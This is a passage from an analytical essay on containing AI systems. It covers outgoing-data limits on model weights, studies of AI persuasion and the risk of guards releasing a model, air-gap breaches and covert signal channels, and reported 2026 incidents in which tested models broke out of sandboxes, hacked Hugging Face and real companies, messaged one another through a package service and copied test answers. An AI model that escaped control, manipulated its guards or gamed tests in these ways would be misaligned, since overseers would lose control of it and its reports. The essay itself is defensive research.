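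The essay calls this a lesser danger than a model escaping with its weights, and compares it to computer viruses. That seems right for an agent that uses a closed model, since the model stays in a data centre that its developer controls. The comparison is less reassuring for an agent that uses an open-weight model, which many companies may offer and people can run themselves. The agent's small files can then move freely, and no single company can turn off the model.

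### Limits on outgoing data

The developer of a closed model has an advantage over the owners of most secrets because the model's weights are so large. A thief can memorise a password, but a two-terabyte file takes a long time to copy out through a narrow connection. The developer can keep the connection narrow by limiting how much data may leave the computers that hold the weights.

This is practical because a language model's normal output is small. Suppose a service sends out ten billion tokens a day, at about four bytes each, for a total of 40 GB. If the developer allows 50 GB a day to leave, at most 10 GB a day is available for anything else. At that rate, a two-terabyte file would take 200 days to leave, the 119 GB file about 12 days, and the 13.5 GB file less than a day and a half. These volumes are invented, but they show that the same limit protects a large model far better than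 a small one.

Lampson similarly suggested in 1973 that a customer who could not close every channel might accept a limit on how much leaked. Even a low limit may not protect a short secret, but it can stretch the theft of a file of many gigabytes from a few hours to several months, giving the developer many chances to notice.

A fixed limit also avoids some of the difficulty of deciding which transfers look suspicious, because it applies whatever the method or data. Like O'Reilly, experts who spoke to Live Science expected a large transfer to stand out on a monitored network. One of them, Watkins, thought something as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not yet copy itself because it needs too much hardware. Palisade Research agrees that large transfers are detectable in principle, but points out that AI companies routinely move large models. Its agents also used several methods, so a defender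 could not look for a single pattern.

Anthropic announced limits of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. They are hard to maintain because developers need approved exceptions to send new models to other data centres and to cloud companies, and somebody has to guard each of these wider connections. An employee could also carry the model out on a hard drive, bypassing the network altogether. If the developer stores a compressed version of the model on the same computers, the limit has to be strict enough to protect the smaller file.

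Outgoing-data limits also don't protect anything that is already public. They would not have stopped the agents that downloaded Qwen from Hugging Face, and a 50-kilobyte set of instructions would pass through almost any limit. The limits are therefore useful mainly for keeping the most capable closed models where they are. Guan and colleagues used the strictest version for their own worm, blocking all traffic out of its virtual machines except what they had specifically allowed. They enforced the rule from outside those machines, where the worm could not change it.

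### How long size will remain a barrier

Developers keep fitting more ability into model files of a given size. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found in *Consumer GPU Model Gap* (2025) that open-weight models able to run on one top gaming card matched the leading models from only about a year earlier.

Epoch AI put the largest model that Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card, can run at about 40 billion parameters. The card has 32 GB of memory, so a model of that size fits at four bits per parameter (20 GB) but not at eight (40 GB). The 27-billion-parameter model that copied itself in Palisade's experiment is below the limit but would also have to be compressed. Palisade ran it on a data-centre chip with 80 GB of memory. It is reasonable to guess that the compressed model would copy itself as successfully on a gaming card, but the experiment did not measure this.

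Falling prices are a less reliable guide to the hardware a copy needs. Suppose the cost of getting a given result from a model fell tenfold in a year. If the whole drop came from needing fewer chips, work that now requires 25 chips would require three a year later. The actual reduction in hardware would probably be smaller, because prices also fall when chips get cheaper, companies serve many customers at once, and competition reduces profits. None of these changes would let an escaped copy run on a smaller machine. Models may also improve faster on benchmarks than at long, messy jobs such as setting up servers and keeping them running.

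Still, the hardware needed for a given level of ability is clearly falling, which is bad for anyone who relies on a model's size to contain it. A developer may be able to keep today's best model in a data centre, but another developer will probably release something comparable that needs far less hardware. In late 2025, AISI put the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months, depending on the measure. If that gap and the one-year lag Epoch AI found both held, abilities that only closed models had would reach open-weight models within months and home computers not very long after.

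How much falling hardware needs matter depends on whether danger comes from a fixed level of ability or from being ahead of everyone else. If a certain level of hacking skill is enough to do serious harm, falling hardware needs will eventually put that skill on millions of machines. But if defenders have already used newer models to repair their systems, last year's model running on a gaming card may achieve little. That protection depends on the repairs being installed, and cheap television boxes often get no security updates at all.

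The largest models may remain hard to move for much longer. Developers can use cheaper computing to run bigger models or to let them reason for longer, so the best system may still need dozens of expensive chips even as last year's becomes portable. That hardware requirement would protect people better against the sudden escape of the most capable AI than against the gradual spread of slightly weaker ones.

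### What would settle the question

A survey could replace much of the guesswork about how scarce suitable hardware is. Security companies already scan the internet for vulnerable machines, and they could estimate how many reachable servers have at least 80 GB of AI memory and poor security. If there were a few hundred, their owners could probably secure most of them within weeks. If there were hundreds of thousands, the hardware shortage that Palisade described as the main bottleneck would be much less of an obstacle than Palisade hoped.

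The copying experiments also need a harder version. Researchers could build a network in which most machines were properly maintained and only a few had suitable chips, have ordinary staff monitor it, and not tell the agent where to go. They could then measure how many working copies existed when the staff first noticed. Repeating the test every few months with the best model that fits on a gaming graphics card would show whether small models were catching up at this task, so people wouldn't have to infer it from benchmarks and prices.

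Developers of closed models could publish how many days it would take to move the complete weights out at the highest rate their limits allow, which outsiders cannot currently work out. An independent team could check the figure by trying to move a harmless file of the same size. If the transfer needed months and staff caught it in the first week, the model's size would be a barrier to theft at that company. If the file got out over a weekend through an approved exception, two terabytes of weights would have been no harder to steal than a much smaller file.

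## Whether an AI could persuade the people guarding it

A model that is too large to steal unnoticed could still get out if someone with the power to release it chose to. The AI-box games showed that people misjudge how well they would resist, but a human played the AI in every game. Researchers have since run much larger experiments in which AI models try to change people's minds, often in competition with human persuaders. The participants were not guarding anything, but the experiments measure how persuasive AI models are in text conversations, which is probably how a gatekeeper would communicate with an isolated AI.

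### Experiments on persuasion

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 people debated online against either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had some personal information about its opponent, it was more persuasive than human debaters in 64.4% of the comparisons that were not ties. The advantage depended on that information. Without it, GPT-4 raised the odds of agreement by only 21% compared with a human opponent in an earlier version of the study, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), and that difference could easily be chance.

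In most persuasion experiments, people lose nothing by giving in. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which both quiz takers and human persuaders had money at stake. Some of the 1,242 participants took a ten-question quiz, with rewards for right answers. Others earned money by talking quiz takers into an assigned answer, which was sometimes wrong. Quiz takers chose the assigned answer 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 59.9% of the time when it was a person. When the assigned answer was wrong, the figures were 45.7% and 35.4%. A second model, DeepSeek v3, was better than people at misleading quiz takers but not significantly better overall.

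The largest study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Nearly 77,000 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, and rated their agreement with a statement about it on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift average agreement by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start. The models persuaded people mainly by giving them many factual claims, some of them false. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point, so personal information mattered much less here than in the GPT-4 debates.

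In 2026 came a much harder test. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. They offered the best human persuaders prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, chose the topics, and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The AI models still did better than every group:

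| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Forty-three of the debaters returned for about eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at each point in their old conversations. After the coaching they produced a shift of 9.7 points, still 4.1 points less than the AI's. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

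Earlier results were less consistent. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI was more persuasive in some studies and people in others, and that differences in context explained much of the disagreement. Some comparisons also put the humans at a disadvantage. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), for example, chatbots clearly beat human advocates, but the humans appeared in videos of 30 to 60 seconds and could not reply to viewers.

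All the models in these experiments are out of date. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and the tested version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024. The newest, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, date from early 2026, and their developers have since released much stronger ones. We can't easily tell how much more persuasive these are. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimated that training a model with ten times the computing power would add only 1.6 points. But two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had refined them differently. A developer could therefore, perhaps unintentionally, make a model considerably more persuasive without making it much better at anything else.

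### From changing an opinion to breaking a rule

A ten-point rise in average agreement does not mean that one person in ten has changed sides, let alone that one guard in ten would release the AI. If guards' willingness to release it ran from 0 (never) to 100 (today), and they acted only above 90, a 12-point shift would be enough for a guard who started at 80 but not for one who started at 10.

Experiments on behaviour fit this picture. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), 14,779 people talked with a model for about seven minutes on average. The conversation raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Most of the extra signatures came from people who already sympathised with the cause. The methods that changed opinions most did not produce the most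 signatures. Supplying facts about the issue worked best on opinions but was the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to act. This suggests that the main danger is a guard who already half believes the AI should go free, and who may need little persuasion to act, rather than a firm opponent converted by a brilliant argument.

Signing a petition is also easy and breaks no rule. In the fourth experiment by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 raised more than three times as much for Save the Children as professional canvassers did, but each person had only a £1 bonus to give away. A guard who let an AI out could lose their job or go to prison, and would have been warned that it might try to escape. Participants in the study did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI, but knowing might not have protected them, since earlier research found that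 labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

A guard's work also differs from the experiments in ways that favour the AI. The political conversations in the 2026 study lasted a median of 14 minutes, whereas a guard might talk with the same system every working day for a year. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This suggests that a single conversation has little lasting effect, but a guard would talk with the AI again the next morning, and the researchers did not test whether repeated conversations sustain the effect. Releasing the AI also takes only a moment, so the guard would not have to stay persuaded.

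An AI could also persuade its guards by offering them something valuable or appealing to their sympathy. *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible* (2018), a paper about messages from extraterrestrials, describes a thought experiment in which researchers run an alien AI in a box on the Moon, with bombs ready to destroy it. The AI offers them a cure for cancer. It also expresses terrible pain, which it blames on small faults in the box. However strict the experiment, the staff still go home with their own feelings about the AI. The scenario is not evidence of how people would respond, but there are now real cases of people taking the side of an AI system.

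### Attachment to AI systems

In 2021, Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, began working with LaMDA, a language model built for conversation. Google had asked him to check whether it used discriminatory language, according to *Artificial Influence* (2023). As they talked, he first suspected and then decided that it was sentient. He published transcripts in which LaMDA likened being switched off to death, according to Thubron in *Google has fired the AI engineer who said its chatbot is sentient*. Lodewick (2022) reported in *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record* that Lemoine also said LaMDA had asked him to find it a lawyer and that he had introduced them. Google put him on leave in June 2022 for talking to outsiders, according to Fox Business' *Google fires employee, a Christian mystic*, and dismissed him the next month.

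Lemoine resembles a gatekeeper more closely than anyone in the experiments. He was a technically skilled employee whose job was to test the system, and after months of contact he broke his employer's confidentiality rules on its behalf. LaMDA was primitive by today's standards, and there is no sign that anyone had instructed it to persuade him. But he is one person, and nobody has counted the testers who talked with similar models and were not persuaded.

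The campaign to keep GPT-4o involved far more people. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, then brought it back after users protested and retired it for good in February 2026. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 posts from the campaign. Many users had practical reasons, such as work they had built around the model's habits. But in a smaller sample of 1,482 posts, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found signs of personal attachment in 402, or 27%. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) mentions one researcher's warning that a model tuned to be emotionally responsive can lead its users to oppose its retirement. This can happen without the model planning it or asking for it.

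The 27% comes only from people who cared enough to post, out of a very large number of users, so it doesn't show how common attachment is. A controlled trial is better for that. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk with a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and another 1,506 talk with it only once. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to produce versions ranging from very warm to cold and formal.

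People enjoyed the warm versions less as the weeks passed, but they became sadder when conversations ended. At the end, 44% of the daily users chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the model. A month with a warm version also raised people's belief that AI systems are really conscious by 4.9 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a cold version. A single conversation had no detectable effect on that belief. Most participants still thought that AI was not conscious, and being sad to say goodbye does not mean that someone would help a model escape. But the trial shows that some of the feelings that might make a guard sympathetic grow with ordinary daily contact, even when the model is not trying to get anything.

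### The arithmetic of several guards

An organisation can protect itself against one sympathetic guard by requiring several people to approve a release. How much this helps depends on the approval rule and on whether the guards decide independently.

Adding guards who can each release an AI alone makes a release more likely. Suppose there are 20 such guards, and each has a 5% chance of giving in at some point during the project. The 5% is invented, because no experiment has measured it. If the guards' decisions are independent, the chance that all 20 hold out is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one gives in is about 64%.

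If two particular people must both agree, the chance falls to 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. If any two of the 20 guards could release the AI together, there would be 190 possible pairs, and the chance that at least two guards give in would be about 26%. An organisation that adopts a two-person rule but gives all its staff a key therefore gets much less protection than it may expect. Requiring five of seven administrators to agree, as the Guillotine design does, lowers the chance to about six in a million.

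All these figures assume independence, and an AI that talks with everyone could easily break it. At the other extreme, imagine a 5% chance that the AI finds an argument that convinces every guard who hears it, and that otherwise it convinces nobody. Each guard still has a 5% chance of giving in, but now they all give in together or not at all:

| Who can release the AI | Independent decisions | All or none convinced |
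|---|---|---|
| Any one of 20 guards | 64% | 5% |
| Any two of 20 guards | 26% | 5% |
| Two named guards | 0.25% | 5% |
| Any five of seven guards | 0.0006% | 5% |

When any one of the 20 guards can act alone, the risk is lower if the same argument would persuade either all of them or none, because the AI no longer gets 20 separate chances. But requiring agreement then has no benefit. If the AI has a 1% chance of finding an argument that persuades every guard, no rule about how many must agree can bring the risk below 1%. To keep the guards' decisions separate, an organisation could have some of them judge the case without hearing what the AI told the others, or choose people with different training and different managers.

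Guards can also raise the alarm, which the table leaves out. Suppose the AI has to approach the 20 guards one at a time, half of those who refuse report the attempt, and a report ends the project. The chance that at least one of them releases the AI then falls from 64% to just under 10%. The AI could reduce its risk by hinting before it asked for anything, so the guards would need to report hints as well. Still, persuading staff to report such approaches without fear of looking foolish might help as much as choosing staff who never give in.

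### Staffing rules

People who favour containment have proposed rotating guards before they become attached to the AI, choosing guards who are hard to manipulate, making the AI's output dull, and keeping the people who talk with it away from the controls. The experiments give some idea of how well each would work.

Rotating guards could limit attachment, which builds up over weeks. But long contact can also make people more suspicious. In the quiz experiment, Claude's lead over the human persuaders began at about 13 points and shrank by about one point with each further question, mostly when Claude was arguing for wrong answers. After quiz takers had stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. A new guard would not have had that experience. Rotation also exposes more people to the AI, which is dangerous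 if any of them can release it alone. Organisations could keep some of the benefit of experience by giving each new guard a record of every time the AI had misled someone.

Babcock and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that screening is practical because few people need direct contact with an isolated AI, but added that those few might face "extremely clever trickery". Deciding whom to screen out is harder. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues divided their participants into 49 overlapping groups by characteristics such as demographics, politics and psychology, and the AI models did significantly better than human persuaders in 45 of them. This leaves an employer no obviously safe group to hire from, though it doesn't show that everyone is equally easy to persuade. The petition experiments suggest that it would be more useful to screen out candidates who already think the AI should be free. Babcock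 and colleagues also listed among the risks that an employee might deliberately release the AI for ideological reasons. But candidates might hide such views, and a guard could adopt them after being hired.

Better evidence supports making the output dull, though the benefit is partial. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues limited the AI to replies of about 50 words, sent after a delay of about 90 seconds, it was no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters. It made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. But it was still as persuasive as a champion debater who had trained for the task, so limiting an AI to short, slow replies does not make it harmless. Removing the conversation also helps somewhat. In the 2025 study of political persuasion, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single written message, so the message kept about two-thirds of the effect.

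Giving the model a cold tone doesn't fully solve the problem either. In the month-long trial, people gradually warmed to the formal versions of the model, and 15.8% of those who said goodbye to the coldest version felt worse afterwards, several times the share for any other version. Restricting the topics of conversation may help more. People who discussed their feelings and personal lives came to rely on the model more than those who discussed government policy, and the gap widened over the month.

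A supervisor also cannot judge how persuasive an AI is by counting manipulative phrases in its transcripts. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. When told to manipulate people, the model used tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt in 30.3% of its replies on public policy. When given only a hidden goal and told not to deceive anyone, it used them in 8.8%, yet it was about as effective on that topic. A filter that removed every threat and guilt trip could therefore leave most of the persuasive power in place. The order of answers can also carry a message, so Babcock and colleagues suggested shuffling them even for an AI limited to a few yes-or-no answers.

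Separating the people who talk with the AI from those who can release it seems the most useful of these rules, because anyone the AI persuades must then get somebody else to release it. Lemoine was completely convinced, but the most he could do was publish transcripts and find a lawyer, and Google kept control of LaMDA throughout. However, people without access can still put pressure on those who have it. GPT-4o's supporters got the model restored this way, though they had no access to OpenAI's computers.

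A guard persuaded by the AI might be more persuasive than the AI itself, since colleagues know and trust each other. If the AI has a 5% chance of persuading a guard, and that guard then has a 30% chance of persuading the person with the key, the combined risk is 1.5%. That is still lower than the 5% risk if the guard held the key. The organisation could reduce the risk further by having the key holder decide from a fixed list of test results, without hearing appeals.

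The rule also has to cover people who don't know they are guards. Babcock and colleagues warned that a seemingly harmless action, such as plugging something in, could release an AI, and that a hidden message might reach someone who doesn't understand what it would lead to. None of the persuasion experiments measures this risk, because someone tricked in this way hasn't changed their mind about anything.

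### How to test real guards

The missing experiment would give people an actual job guarding an isolated model for several months, with a clear rule against releasing it. They would agree at the start to unannounced drills, like the fake scam emails employers send staff to see who clicks. One group would guard a model instructed to get itself released, and another would guard a model that simply did its work. The release switch would secretly connect to a second sealed system. Researchers could count how many guards used it and how many reported an attempt, and measure how long each took.

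Such a test could not copy the real stakes exactly. Akbulut and colleagues point out that causing real harm in an experiment would be unethical, and their participants made choices about invented charities, investment funds and food supplements. A guard who believed they had released something dangerous might also be badly distressed, so the researchers would have to tell them the truth at once. But an employee who risks losing a good job has much more reason to resist persuasion than a survey participant with £1 to give away.

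The test would need to be large. If 60 guards all held out, researchers could say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 5% of such guards would give in. They would need about 300 guards to lower that limit to 1%, and about 3,000 to lower it to 0.1%. They would also have to repeat the test with each much stronger model, since guards who resisted the earlier one might still give in.

A cheaper experiment could test whether guards give in independently of one another. Researchers could take the messages that had worked on one guard and show them to many others who had never spoken with the AI. Requiring several people to agree would offer much of the protection expected from the simple arithmetic if hardly anyone else gave in, but would add very little if most of them did.

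## How well air gaps and AI test environments have held

An AI system doesn't need to persuade a guard if there is another way out. Human attackers have been crossing air gaps for decades, and in 2026 AI models repeatedly escaped the sandboxes where companies were testing them. Both records help show how likely such an escape is, but they involve different barriers and attackers, so neither can substitute for the other.

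### Stuxnet and the Pentagon breach

Stuxnet, the best-known attack on an air-gapped site, was a computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The computers controlling the plant's centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, had no internet connection. The worm reached them on removable drives that people carried in. It changed the centrifuges' speed while showing the operators normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that it may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, roughly a tenth of those installed. A Belarusian security company found the worm in June 2010, at least a year after its makers released it. Researchers and journalists widely attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has admitted making it.

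Stuxnet's makers needed people to get the worm across the air gap. Symantec, an American security company, traced the infections it had on record to five organisations in Iran. In 2019 the journalists Kim Zetter and Huib Modderkolk reported that Dutch intelligence had recruited an engineer who helped get the worm into the plant. Its makers also could not count on communicating with it once it was inside, so they put everything it needed for the sabotage into a program of about half a megabyte that did not have to send anything back out.

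An isolated AI would instead start on the inside, without agents or a budget, and would have to get its weights out to escape with its abilities. Even the 13.5 GB model from the earlier calculations is 27,000 times the size of Stuxnet.

A 2008 breach of US military networks is a closer comparison, because the attackers wanted to get information out. William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, described it in *Foreign Affairs* in 2010. Someone put an infected flash drive into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East, and the malware spread unnoticed through classified and unclassified systems. The classified network was separate from the public internet, but people moved drives between the two. The military spent nearly 14 months cleaning its computers and banned removable drives for more than a year. Public accounts don't establish what the attackers took, if anything.

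### How people have crossed air gaps

Both attacks relied on portable storage media, the usual way to cross an air gap. In 2021 the security company ESET reviewed 17 sets of malicious tools that attackers had built to target air-gapped networks, and all 17 used USB drives.

Sometimes a person with authorised access takes the data. Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst, copied hundreds of thousands of documents from classified networks onto discs and gave them to WikiLeaks in 2010. They included about 250,000 diplomatic cables, which came to roughly 1.6 GB of text, far less than even a small language model. Manning's job included reading such documents, so no technical barrier had failed.

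Attackers can also tamper with equipment before it arrives, which is known as a supply-chain attack. Soviet agents hid bugs in typewriters that the United States shipped to its diplomats in the Soviet Union, and American investigators found 16 bugged typewriters in 1984. The typewriters had no network connection, but the bugs transmitted keystrokes by radio to listeners nearby.

Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these cases, because victims often keep breaches secret, some have probably never noticed theirs, and nobody counts the air gaps that held. The cases do show that determined governments can cross an air gap, usually with help from someone who knowingly or unknowingly carries something across. This is a warning for any organisation that relies on an air gap and lets its staff bring in flash drives, but it is weaker evidence about an AI whose only possible helpers are the people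 guarding it.

### Signals from unconnected machines

A computer gives off heat, sound, light and radio waves as it works, and any of these can carry information. In 1985 the Dutch engineer Wim van Eck showed that people could reconstruct the picture on a computer screen from its radio emissions, from up to hundreds of metres away. More recently, Mordechai Guri and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel have published many experiments in which they used software on an isolated machine to send data through such signals.

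Most of these channels are very slow. The table below compares four of them at the highest rate the researchers reported for each, assuming the channel runs continuously without errors. A 256-bit key is a typical secret key for encryption. The two models are the 27-billion-parameter model compressed to four bits per parameter, and the assumed leading model of two trillion parameters.

| Signal | Highest rate | Distance | Time for a 256-bit key | Time for 13.5 GB of weights | Time for 2,000 GB of weights |
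|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat (2015) | 8 bits an hour | 40 cm | 32 hours | 1.5 million years | 228 million years |
| Fan noise (2016) | 900 bits an hour | 8 m | 17 minutes | 13,700 years | 2 million years |
| Radio waves from memory chips (2024) | 1,000 bits a second | a few metres | 0.3 seconds | 3.4 years | 507 years |
| Disk-drive light (2017) | 4,000 bits a second | line of sight | under 0.1 seconds | 10 months | 127 years |

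A channel that could leak a password before anyone noticed may therefore be useless for stealing a large model. Using many machines at once would speed up the transfer, but not enough. If a hundred machines could each send 1,000 bits a second without interfering with one another, the two-terabyte file would still take about five years. A person who carried a two-terabyte drive out of the building in ten minutes would move data at about 27 gigabits a second.

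The slow channels matter more if the AI doesn't need to send its weights out. The 50-kilobyte set of instructions that defines an OpenClaw agent would take less than seven minutes to send at 1,000 bits a second, and someone outside could then run it on a public model. An accomplice on an outside network could also use a stolen password.

In all of Guri's experiments, however, the researchers had a receiver nearby, ready for the signal. An isolated AI would need somebody to put one there or would have to find a suitable device that was already listening. Operators can make this harder by keeping phones out of the room, shielding the machines and leaving empty space around them. Babcock and colleagues were right to list radio leakage among the channels a container should close, but searching bags is probably a higher priority for a developer worried about losing its model's weights.

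### The sandbox failures of 2026

Developers test how well their models can hack by putting them in a sandbox with some target systems and telling them to break in and find a hidden piece of text. They usually switch off the public product's safeguards to find out the most the model can do. Most of the containment failures of 2026 happened during such tests.

In April, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview described the earliest case. A researcher had asked an early version of the model to escape from a sandbox that was supposed to reach only a few chosen services. The model got out by exploiting flaws to gain broad internet access, and emailed the researcher as instructed. It also posted details of the escape on several obscure public websites without being asked. The model's weights were on a separate system, which it did not show it could reach.

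OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of their sandbox during an internal hacking test, though nobody had asked them to. The sandbox had no direct internet connection, but it had a limited path to an internal service for installing software packages. The models found a flaw in that service that its makers did not know about, and used it to get online. They then broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

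According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained passwords and keys. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. The Record reported that Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets.

OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. Agents first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, during training, and were leaving one another messages in the package service. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity at the time, but the people who responded to an outage of the service in early July did not realise how important the activity was. They rebuilt the service by 8 July, and the agents got back online the same day. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had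 attacked it. The alert that led OpenAI to its own models came three days later.

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its old tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found that, across six of them, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Irregular, a company that specialises in such evaluations, ran the test environment. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the most serious case, a model got into a database with several hundred rows of a company's real data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed anything.

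Models from Meta and Google also broke into real companies during tests in Irregular's environment. *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* (Mann) reports that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 got online because of a set-up error, broke into a company and changed its internal systems. In September, Google confirmed that Gemini had broken into three companies in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the fictional target in that test had the same name as a real company. Irregular told Sabin that the same security issues had caused the incidents at the other laboratories, and that it had since fixed those issues.

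The mildest and most disputed case involved the Chinese company Moonshot. Frontier Security, an American start-up, was testing Moonshot's model Kimi K3 in a sandbox that blocked most websites but allowed a few for software maintenance, including GitHub, where programmers share code. 每日经济新闻's *Kimi K3“越狱”，跑到GitHub“抄答案”！是失控还是测试有漏洞？* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, says that the model found the test's answers on GitHub and copied them. The model attacked nothing, and Moonshot declined to comment.

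Frontier Security used a free testing tool from AISI. *Kimi K3也失控了…学霸AI逃离沙箱只为找答案* (衡宇, 2026) reports that AISI rejected the company's account and blamed the testers' configuration of the tool, while Frontier Security replied that it had used the default settings. In either case, the model used a website that the sandbox allowed, which is cheating on a test but hardly an escape.

### None of these systems was air-gapped

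All of these sandboxes had some connection to the outside. Anthropic's sandbox for Mythos Preview could reach a few services, and OpenAI's could install packages. Irregular's environment was online, and Kimi K3 had access to GitHub. The incidents are therefore good evidence of how developers isolate models in practice, but they provide very little evidence about how well a true air gap would work.

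In addition, the models ran outside the sandboxes. OpenAI describes its sandboxes as virtual computers that carry out a model's actions. The model runs on other machines, which have to communicate with the sandbox. Even the stricter rules in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which ban internet access by default, allow this connection. To put such a test behind an air gap, a developer would have to move the chips that run the model behind it as well.

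In *What went wrong* (Gold, 2026), Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said that stricter isolation might mean a company has to fly engineers who are used to running everything in the cloud to a data centre to plug into the network there. In the AFP report *When the sandbox isn't safe* (2026), Gang Wang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, suggested cutting the internet connection entirely.

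Cutting the connection would have closed the routes that the models took in all of these cases. It might not have closed every route, because people also carry a model's work out of isolation. *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories* (Miner, 2026) discusses flaws that Pillar Security found in four AI programming tools. The agent stayed inside its sandbox, but it could write a file there that a trusted program outside would later run. An air gap has the same weakness if engineers copy code that an AI wrote onto a drive and run it on a connected computer. Stuxnet got into Natanz by the same method in the opposite direction, and the person carrying the drive need not know that anything is wrong.

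### Carelessness or capability

The run of failures may be due to companies' carelessness. If so, the models mostly escaped through security gaps that people had left open, and better checks would have contained them. Another possible explanation is that models have become good enough at hacking to escape sandboxes that would have held earlier models, so the failures will continue even if companies are careful.

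Most of the cases fit the first reading. The models in Anthropic's tests used basic techniques once they were online and did not have to break out of anything. Anthropic later admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It also searched recent internal tests run in its own sandbox software and found that models had exploited various configuration mistakes but had never broken through the sandbox to reach something outside. That is reassuring, although Anthropic was checking its own software, and its automated monitors may have missed something.

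Anthropic, Meta and Google were all customers of Irregular, and their announcements describe the same faulty arrangement, so the number of companies involved makes the problem look more widespread than the evidence supports. Google's incidents happened in May but became public in September, after OpenAI's disclosure had led other companies to look through their records. The cluster of announcements in one summer therefore doesn't show that models suddenly started escaping that summer.

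OpenAI's case is the best evidence for the second reading. The company had restricted the network, but its models found an unknown flaw, and then found another way out after engineers rebuilt the service. Mythos Preview also got through a restricted connection, though it was following instructions. Palisade Research director Jeffrey Ladish told AFP that containment will get harder because models will get better at hiding what they do.

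The two readings are compatible. An open connection is dangerous only if the model can do something with it, and a chatbot from 2022 would have done very little with the access that Irregular left open by mistake. Small mistakes also do more harm when the model is capable. OpenAI's package service was an ordinary convenience that would probably have been harmless with a weaker model.

The tests themselves may have been part of the cause. The hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages. In two of Anthropic's three incidents, the model looked elsewhere after it had trouble reaching its intended target. A model trained to keep trying has a strong reason to look outside the sandbox when it is given a problem it can't solve. Anthropic now asks testers to confirm that each task is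 solvable before they start.

The models also differed in what they did once they were out. Claude Opus 4.7 kept attacking after recognising that its target was real. Claude Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but decided it was not, partly because it thought a date in 2026 must be fake. A newer research model and Gemini both stopped when they realised that their targets were real. Anthropic cautions that three incidents are too few to establish that newer models behave better. This kind of protection also depends on the model's behaviour rather than on a barrier, and OpenAI's agents continued even when they described an attack in their own notes as arguably unauthorised.

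### A test that would separate the explanations

Researchers could find out how much each explanation contributes by varying the model and the sandbox separately. They would build one sandbox inside a second one that has no internet access, so that an escape would do no harm. After an independent team checked that the inner sandbox was set up correctly, they would ask several generations of models to escape from it. If carelessness is the main problem, the newest models should do no better than the old ones against a sandbox without mistakes. If newer models escape from a sandbox that held older ones, capability is the problem, and checking the settings will not be enough.

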